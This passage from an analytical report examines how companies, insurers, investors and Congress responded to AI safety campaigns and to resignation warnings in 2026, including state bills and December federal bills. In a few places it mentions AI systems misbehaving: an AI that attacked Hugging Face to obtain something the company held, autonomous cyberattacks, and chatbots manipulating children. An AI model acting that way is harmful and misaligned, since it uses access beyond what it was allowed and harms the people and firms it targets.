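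Annual reports show a similar pattern. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025 (The Conference Board, 2025). The most common worry was reputation, which 38% mentioned, while one in five mentioned cybersecurity (Fortune, 2025). Lawyers draft these disclosures defensively (National Law Review, *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, 2025), so some of the increase may come from firms copying each other's wording.

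People rank AI risks higher when they look further ahead. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), 4% of respondents picked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as the top global risk for 2026, placing it eighth. According to AI CERTs, it ranked fifth over a ten-year horizon. The respondents, surveyed in August and September 2025, included academics and officials as well as executives.

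None of these figures measures belief in extinction risk, but an older poll did. At a Yale summit in June 2023, 42% of 119 chief executives said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. That was a small group at one event, a few weeks after the extinction statement came out, so the result is a poor guide to what executives think now. It does suggest that executives would not find the idea too strange to discuss.

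Owners of small firms have more immediate problems than AI risk. In a survey of 751 American owners in early 2026, 53% called inflation their biggest challenge, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Small Business Confidence Slips as Economic Uncertainty Grows* (2026). Many owners also like AI. WICPA's *Most small business owners are ‘happy’ with AI advances, survey finds* (2026) reports that 74% of 610 owners used AI tools and that 58% said AI had made them happier as owners. Cybersecurity is the AI risk they do worry about. About two-thirds of owners in a survey by the insurer Nationwide feared that using AI would make their firms easier to attack, according to Risk & Insurance's *Small and Mid-Market Business Owners Navigate Economic Pressures While Prioritizing Workforce*.

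Two later surveys suggest that executives stayed focused on their own firms after the warnings of September 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*, reports that 53% of chief executives were planning reductions in some areas and 86% were redesigning roles, career paths and teams. EY (2026) found senior leaders willing to accept higher costs and slower rollouts to protect their data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single supplier. EY sells advice on these matters, so it has an interest in the finding. Still, an executive who is already willing to delay a product to keep control of an AI system has accepted part of the campaigners' argument.

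### Who took sides on California's safety bills

Businesses have argued about AI safety law most publicly in California. In 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers, take precautions and be able to shut them down. An affiliate of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's three sponsors.

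The California Senate Judiciary Committee published an early list of 41 supporters of the bill. About 20 of them seem to be companies or investment firms, nearly all small. Many worked in AI, and some already had ties to safety research. Elicit, for example, grew out of a non-profit that worked on AI alignment. The sponsors had found some business support, but much of it probably came from people who already agreed with them. The software company Notion and the AI developer Magic joined later, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*.

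The bill's opponents included much better-known companies. Meta and Google wrote to lawmakers against it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter that about 140 AI start-ups signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. Several times fewer start-ups supported the bill. Neither number shows what start-ups in general thought, because each side recruited from its own network and a founder may find it hard to refuse an influential investor.

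Much of the case against the bill was about small firms, even though the bill targeted models that cost over $100 million to train. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that developers might be unable to comply if they released open-source models, whose code others can use and modify, and that small businesses would then lose tools they need to compete with larger ones. This concern is reasonable because a rule can hurt firms it doesn't directly regulate. Y Combinator argued in its letter that the law should hold people who misuse AI responsible, not the developers.

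Other claims were less fair. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that a letter from start-ups said developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse, which Wiener called "categorically false". The early version of the bill required developers to certify some safety findings under penalty of perjury. A developer who lied to the state could therefore have faced prosecution, but honestly failing to foresee a misuse is not perjury.

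The best business argument for the bill came from Notion (2024), which builds its products on other companies' AI models. Its co-founder Simon Last wrote to the governor that the bill would put no new burden on the firm, and that it would be "unrealistic and crippling" to make firms like Notion ensure the safety of systems they had not developed. He added that a disaster caused by one AI product could destroy customers' trust in all of them and lead to worse regulation later. The letter mentions cyberattacks and biological weapons but not extinction.

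Almost any firm that buys AI, including a bank or a hospital, could use Notion's argument. But most of the supporters who signed were technology firms, so it is unclear whether the argument would persuade anyone else.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce had told legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that the bill was beyond repair, and it later said it had helped secure the veto (CalChamber, 2024). Newsom's stated reason, that small models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, resembles one of the chamber's arguments. But prominent researchers such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford also opposed the bill, so the veto can't be credited to the chamber alone.

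Wiener returned in 2025 with the milder SB 53. To meet objections, legislators removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Main duties** | Test the largest models, prevent catastrophic misuse, be able to shut models down | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents |
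| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation (early version) | $1 million per violation |
| **Businesses in favour** | About 20 small firms and investors at first, later Notion and Magic | Anthropic and about six small firms |
| **Businesses against** | Meta, Google, Y Combinator and about 140 start-ups, chambers of commerce | Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress and other trade groups |
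| **Outcome** | Vetoed | Signed into law |

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53 only "unless amended". One of its remaining objections was that the bill exempted smaller developers, some of which, it argued, could build dangerous models. Anthropic supported the bill because the leading developers already did most of what it required, and a law would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by doing less. This argument suits a company that already follows the rules, but it also implies that the law would change little at first.

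New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 included penalties of up to $30 million. Investors objected to its safety protocols and annual audits (Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*). The Business Council of Westchester, a local chamber with over 1,000 members, warned that the bill could discourage firms from using AI at all (*As Westchester embraces AI, RAISE Act threatens to hold us back*). Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the text with something close to California's SB 53 (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). When she signed the amended bill that December, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) called the similarity "a positive step".

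In both states, business opposition softened after politicians weakened the bill. Campaigners got laws they might not have got otherwise, but gave up the audits that would have let outsiders check what companies publish. A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to make acceptable this way, because a milder version would not prevent superintelligence from being built.

### Insurers that stop covering AI

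Insurance can make AI risk a financial concern for firms that ignore campaigners. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording to exclude losses from generative AI. Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry, wrote three versions for general liability policies, which cover claims that a business has harmed someone. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusions' definition of generative AI includes any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses.

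Insurers don't have to use the wording. An insurer that chooses to use it submits it to state regulators and can then add it to a customer's policy at renewal. By July 2026 more insurers were doing so, according to a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). W. R. Berkley has gone further and introduced an exclusion it calls "absolute", according to Jones Day's *Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026), and S&P Global reports that AIG and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to limit their liability.

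MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* gives the example of a five-person marketing firm that uses AI to write an advertisement. A competitor sues over a slogan, and the owner learns that the insurer excluded AI claims at the last renewal, so the firm has to pay its own legal costs.

An owner who knows about such an exclusion has a reason to be more careful with AI. But MoneyGeek says that many don't know, and even those who do can't learn from the exclusion which precautions would help. Insurers would help more if they covered AI losses on condition that firms took particular precautions, just as cyber insurers often require secure logins. At least one start-up, Testudo, is beginning to insure AI risks. But 27% of the small-business owners in Nationwide's survey had dropped some optional cover in the past year to save money, so many may not want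 to pay for a separate AI policy.

Insurance is a weak tool against extinction risk. The marketing firm's lawsuit has nothing to do with superintelligence, and making the firm more careful would not slow the companies that might build it. Insurers could put conditions on those companies directly, but a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt both the developer and its insurer, and extinction would leave nobody to make a claim. An insurer therefore has no financial reason to charge for that risk. The exclusions are more useful to campaigners as an example, because a lawmaker who suspects activists of exaggerating may be more impressed that insurers, who make money by taking on risk, don't want to cover ordinary uses of AI.

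### What shareholder votes have achieved

Investors can ask a company for changes through a shareholder proposal, which goes to a vote at the annual meeting. The vote is usually advisory, so the board can ignore a proposal that passes. Proposals on AI have mostly concerned misinformation, data and board oversight. At Microsoft in December 2023, a proposal on misinformation from generative AI got 21% of the vote, according to Fortune (2024).

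Later shareholder proposals seem to have done worse. In 2026, a proposal asking Meta to report on how it oversees its use of data for AI got about 10% of the vote, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI*. A similar proposal at Alphabet, Google's parent company, got 12%.

However, much of the gap between Microsoft and Meta comes from the way Meta counts votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns an estimated 13.5% of Meta's stock but controls more than 60% of the votes, because some of his shares carry ten votes each (Sustainable Investor, *AI proposals ask tech giants to go beyond platitudes*). If he voted against the proposal, the 10% in favour came from the other 40% of votes, so about a quarter of the votes outside his control supported it. That is slightly more than at Microsoft, though the two proposals asked for different things. No outside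 campaign could win such a vote at Meta without Zuckerberg's support.

Arguing that a proposal would save money has not been enough to win support either. Another 2026 proposal asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to a board committee's charter. Its supporters pointed to a recent settlement between Alphabet and its shareholders, and argued that better oversight would reduce the cost of future lawsuits (PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*). The proposal got under 4% of the vote. Investors may have thought that changing a charter would make little practical difference.

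Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026) also reports that support for activist proposals has fallen in recent years, and that the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have reduced theirs. Those three hold large stakes in most big American companies, so a campaign would probably gain more from persuading one of them than from filing another proposal.

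### What might persuade an executive

The best evidence on outreach comes from trials with politicians or the public, including those by Schiff and Schiff and by Zelizer, so applying the results to executives involves some guesswork.

Warnings about jobs were the most popular message with the American public in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, but they may be the worst one for chief executives. More than half of the executives in KPMG's survey were planning job reductions and could take such a warning as criticism. Executives may also be less keen to put safety before innovation, judging by Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

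The Hugging Face incident seems more promising. It worked well in Engagious' focus groups, and the victim was a company targeted only because it held something that another firm's AI was trying to obtain. Executives already worry about cybersecurity, so they might see themselves in that story more readily than voters did. But they might respond by buying better security software and think no more about superintelligence.

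Who delivers the message may matter too. The Brazilian mayors in Hjort and colleagues' trial heard about reminder letters at a session that their own association hosted. For small firms, the messenger could be a chamber of commerce or an insurance agent. In Nationwide's survey, 63% of small-business owners worked with an insurance agent. The Westchester chamber already runs a programme in which local firms share good practice on AI. But the chamber also opposed the RAISE Act, so an AI safety group might have to start with something the chamber's members want, such as advice on the new insurance exclusions.

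A chamber of that size could also run a useful trial. It could invite a random half of its 1,000 members to a session about AI incidents at other businesses and the other half to one about catastrophic risk, then ask everyone to sign the same letter in favour of safety testing. If 3% of one group signed and at least 7% of the other did, the trial would probably detect the difference.

Deciding what to ask executives to do is harder than designing the message. Sending reminder letters brought the mayors more tax revenue, but a firm that refuses to buy from a reckless AI developer bears the whole cost and gets only a tiny share of the benefit, while its competitors can keep using the cheaper or better product. Some requests avoid this problem because they cost almost nothing. For example, a firm could ask its AI supplier for the safety plan that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. When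 a request would be more expensive, campaigners should instead ask executives to support a law that applies to their competitors too.

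## The September 2026 warnings and the response in Congress

Only Congress could pass a safety law covering every AI company in the United States, and it had never passed one on catastrophic risk. In September 2026 a researcher's resignation led dozens of members of Congress to call for action within three days. None of the campaigns described so far got so many lawmakers to speak up so quickly. By early December some of these lawmakers had written detailed bills, but Congress had not passed any.

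### The warnings

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic because neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. In his view, AI developers sincerely think that their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and gave up his shares in the company.

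Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years, though neither researcher said that it would.

On Wednesday Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that Washington needed to wake up. By Friday dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. The next Monday, Lennard (2026) reported in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had joined calls to slow AI development.

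Members of Congress can post on X with little effort or risk, so their actions over the next three months are a better guide to how seriously they took the warnings.

### Four proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, already had a bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into every AI system. Lieu promoted it after Coxon's post. Moran was more cautious and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". The bill was still pending in mid-November, according to *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026). House Democrats have since picked Lieu for their leadership team (Williams, 2026, *House Democrats Select New Leadership Team for 2027*), which should improve the bill's chances.

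Other lawmakers wanted a select committee, a special panel focused on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed one in September, and Lieu privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. Some members objected that it would take work away from existing committees. Senator Ben Ray Luján made a similar proposal on 29 September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress argues for a joint committee of both chambers, mainly to deal with AI systems that do AI research by themselves. The idea was still under discussion in late November.

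Support for a select committee is weak evidence that lawmakers are alarmed, though. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong, but backed the committee because it would mean the lawmaker's staff didn't have to learn about AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development and create a federal agency to ban superintelligence. ethanelasky considers it much more ambitious than any other pending bill. Their bill is the closest American equivalent to the one ControlAI wrote for the UK Parliament.

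According to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), a Senate bill had the best chance of any proposal of becoming law before 2027. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating it with two Republicans, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and majority leader John Thune. Cruz said it addressed catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, a much narrower set of risks than Coxon warned about.

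The senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

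Gold's sources thought the senators might introduce the bill within a week, but they didn't. By 16 September the chance to act before the midterm elections had almost gone, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks later Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said a committee could now take up the bill only after the election, in the last weeks of the old Congress. By 4 December other bills had overtaken it.

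### The midterms and the December bills

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take control on 3 January 2027. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, point out that this gives them subpoena power, so they can force company executives to testify and hand over documents. Hakeem Jeffries, who had not decided in September whether to back a select committee, is about to become speaker of the House.

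AI safety also came up in the race for Senate majority leader. In a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen on 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, named it as one of three priorities for the party, with affordability and accountability (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked for a plan from the first day, suggested a select committee and wanted Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to regulate AI quickly.

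In the first week of December lawmakers published two new bills, which joined a revised version of an older one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three:

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
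| **Who tests the models** | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| **Main rule** | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, but it may be partly because Democrats wrote most of the new bills, whereas two Republicans had helped negotiate the September draft.

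The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing extinction risk. It would let the government limit how fast a company's AI improves and require meaningful human oversight, which in effect would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. However, most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Coxon and Marks were worried about the next few years, so the delay is a serious weakness.

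These bills still need Republican votes. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. President Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

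Trump's administration has moved faster than Congress, although Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, his administration was in effect already requiring approval before release, which the MONITOR Act would formalise. A White House body called the SI Force had also told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

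### The groundwork in Washington

Advocacy groups had lobbied Congress on AI risk for years before the September 2026 warnings. One of them, the Center for AI Policy, was a non-profit founded in 2023 to push for strong safety laws. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported in 2025 that its staff, equivalent to about six full-time employees, had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. He was startled by how many congressional staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks.

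The meetings led three offices to accept the group's edits to their bills, though none of those bills passed. In February 2025 the group brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to show staffers interactive demonstrations of AI risks. It also sent Congress 15 proposals for the annual defence and spending bills.

Green-Lowe wrote that the group met about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and the Senate. That seems overstated, since 406 meetings over seven quarters average 58 per quarter, and Congress has 535 voting members. The group probably met with a few offices often, or with many offices once or twice.

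Its model legislation looks more influential in hindsight. The 2025 version proposed compulsory private audits and a government office that could block a model whose audit it found unsatisfactory. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts similarly combine independent testing with a government power to block models. The similarity doesn't prove that the sponsors used the group's text, since state bills such as California's SB 1047 had also included audits.

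Green-Lowe's report was an appeal for money. Donors had turned the group down, and he wrote that it would close within 30 days without new funds. He also predicted that the staff it knew would ask for its advice after a "warning shot". The warning came a year later, but the group could not give that advice if it had run out of money.

ControlAI has also held briefings in Washington, but its Canadian campaign shows more clearly what one adviser can do. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) reports personally briefing over 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025. Over 40 Canadian parliamentarians publicly support ControlAI's statement. If Ishual briefed all of them, the conversion rate is about 30%, which is lower than in Britain but still impressive for one person.

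Public campaigns had also reached some members of Congress. Sanders worked with campaigners on a video and a panel months before he promised a bill to ban superintelligence.

### Why Congress reacted in September

Coxon's resignation set the timing of the calls for action, which began within a day of it. But Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, asks why a junior researcher had such an effect when others had made the same claims for years. Geoffrey Hinton, a far more eminent scientist, left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Neither departure produced a comparable rush of statements from Congress, so an insider's sacrifice can't be the whole explanation.

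The support from Coxon's former colleagues may have mattered more. A company can portray someone who quits after four months as disgruntled or inexperienced, but it can't easily do that to researchers it still employs. Coxon's sacrifice may have helped the public trust him, too. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

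Recent incidents probably explain why lawmakers found the warning believable. The Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, had already made catastrophic risk more credible to focus groups. LaCasse connects lawmakers' proposals to growing concern about such events in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Sanders planned a briefing for senators in response to the incidents. Members of Congress spend most of August away from Washington, so their relative silence between July and September is not good evidence that the incidents had no effect.

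The bills suggest that some lawmakers were already working on the problem. LaCasse writes that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive for the Senate bill. But Gold, whose article LaCasse cites, describes the bill as already in progress, and AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on its text two days after Coxon's post. Senators rarely draft a bill in two days, so the resignation more likely sped up negotiations that had begun earlier, perhaps because of the incidents or the lobbying.

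Groundwork may explain why lawmakers had something to propose, though it can't explain why the surge came that week. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the alarm to press for a vote on a bill of their own. They had published a framework for AI law three years before. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill gave environmental groups a similar opening to promote solutions they already had.

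The election was eight weeks away, and some Democrats saw an advantage in the issue. Representative Joe Morelle said that Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. Yet only 1% of Americans in Gallup's September poll named advanced technology as the country's main problem, so few members could have expected AI to decide their race. Kelly, Gallego, Sanders and Cruz were not up for re-election in 2026. Lawmakers also kept working on AI after the vote, and their December bills were more detailed than any they had proposed in September. The election therefore seems to have affected how the parties talked about AI more than whether they cared about it.

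Researchers could test these explanations with records that mostly exist already:

- **Incidents or Coxon.** They could count lawmakers' statements about AI risk for each week from June. A rise in late July would favour the incidents, and a sudden jump on 9 September would favour Coxon.
- **Groundwork.** Advocacy groups could release their meeting records. If the meetings mattered, offices that had several should have spoken sooner, or proposed more, than offices of the same party and on the same committees that had none.
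- **The election.** Members in close races should have spoken more than those in safe seats or not on the ballot.
- **Public concern.** Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low up to 2025. Daily figures for September 2026 would show whether the public's interest rose before lawmakers spoke or afterwards.

Evidence on the effect of earlier lobbying would be the hardest to interpret, because groups prefer to meet lawmakers who are already interested. Until someone studies this, the most plausible account is that the incidents and years of lobbying prepared a fairly small group of lawmakers, and that Coxon and his colleagues gave them an audience. Although a campaign can't arrange a resignation, it can have a bill drafted before one happens.

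### Republican leaders and industry money

Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers in September, showed little urgency. The House had only four working days left before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow data-centre bill and gave no sign of wanting broader rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also cites Trump's opposition to regulation as an obstacle. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but saw no quick way to do it.

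Members who support strict rules also risk attracting well-funded opponents. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Axios reported in *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* that committees that want lighter regulation have spent record amounts against state candidates who want tougher rules.

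The threat of such spending can influence lawmakers who never become a target. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, told Axios that leading on AI in a statehouse can be isolating, because one or two legislators often face some of the world's biggest companies. She belongs to a private group chat in which nine Democratic legislators from seven states compare what lobbyists tell them. Alex Bores, who founded the group, said it had influenced New York's RAISE Act. He and his co-sponsor dropped a weakened section on audits, partly because others in the group feared it would become the most any state could ask for.

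Industry money did not stop the Democrats, the party most interested in regulation, from winning Congress. It may still have affected some results, since voters were choosing on many other issues and the committees concentrate on particular races. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI leaders had become a serious political liability. That may help campaigners who oppose the companies, but it is awkward for those who quote company heads in their briefings.

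### Whether extreme warnings damage credibility

The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong also said, more generally, that people who came with extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. Other lawmakers may agree but keep quiet, since few politicians want to publicly dismiss a warning about human survival.

*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a reply on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people are good at spotting dishonesty, so campaigners who hide their main worry behind jobs or water use will sound false and lose trust. That is a good argument against pretending, but it doesn't require an adviser to open with extinction or give a date. If 2030 passes safely, opponents will quote "by the end of the decade" for years, even though Coxon said only that AI could kill everyone by then. An estimate such as Hubinger's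 is easier to defend, as long as lawmakers understand it as a risk and not a prediction.

A warning can also affect someone it doesn't convince. This lawmaker accepted that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a committee for that purpose.

### Whether the warnings distract or serve the industry

Lennard argues that talk of existential risk lets technology companies avoid the harms that people already know about. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and AI in classrooms was growing across party lines when the company heads called for a slowdown.

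Experiments have found little sign that such warnings make people care less about present-day harms, and Congress did not obviously forget those harms either. In the week after Coxon's post, the AI bill that House leaders planned to bring to the floor was about data centres. Hickenlooper's letter mentions entry-level jobs, energy bills and farmers' water before catastrophe. Lennard's worry is stronger when applied to the next Congress, which will have limited time and might spend most of it on advanced AI. But Democrats are just as likely to spend it on Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced hostile hearings in December about chips that had reached China. More investigations will follow.

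Other critics think the warnings are good for business. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending so much money, and argue that the government could use existing laws. Ball objects that the industry has set the terms of the debate. He thinks journalists and politicians assume that the people who build AI know best what it will do.

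A financial motive doesn't explain Coxon's post well, since he gave up his shares and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell during the alarm. A financial motive fits the companies better. One day after Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company meant to use it. The Senate draft then under discussion would have overridden state laws, as AI companies have long wanted. Campaigners therefore have reason to check which existing laws a bill would override, as well as what new rules it would add.

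Existing laws could deal with many present-day harms, but they mostly punish companies after the harm is done, which would not help with extinction. Ball's point about expertise is harder to answer, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world. That is a reason for Congress to seek advice from outside the companies, and all three December bills would require outside testing.

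There is also a dispute over who should do the testing. ethanelasky heard of draft conditions that would exclude non-profits and bar evaluators from hiring people who had recently left AI companies or taking money from funders connected to those companies. Such rules would prevent some conflicts of interest, but they could also exclude METR and Apollo, two of the best-known testing organisations.

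### Hidden funding

Some conservatives accuse AI safety campaigns of astroturfing, which means disguising a well-funded operation as a grassroots movement. Their main example is Humans First. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that it grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early funding from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In March 2026, Humans First held a meeting in New York for activists from the left and right. A month later, it relaunched as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, a long-standing Trump ally. Publisher Jordan Schachtel compared the relaunch to changing the wrapper on a product.

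Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years and that Humans First had separated from the center before she arrived. She said that she had joined because of stories about chatbots manipulating children, and that the attempt to unite left and right had failed because the two sides work so differently. Both accounts could be true, since a donor can pay to start a group whose later members sincerely believe in its cause.

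In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. By December his administration was doing something close to that. The incidents and the September warnings may explain the change better than the letter does, but the White House at least had reason to listen to the people who signed it.

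One critic, a conservative advocacy group called the Bull Moose Project, counted $5.9 billion in funding from the effective altruism movement over six years. That total includes money for left-of-centre political causes and general charitable grants, so it is a poor measure of how much went to AI.

In September the charge spread to groups publicising the warnings, when Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing them. Anthropic has openly funded one side of the debate, giving $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. But the September alarm began with a researcher accusing the company of recklessness, which would be unusual for a campaign on Anthropic's behalf. Groups that take money from people close to an AI company would still do well to tell lawmakers so at the first meeting, before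 an opponent does.
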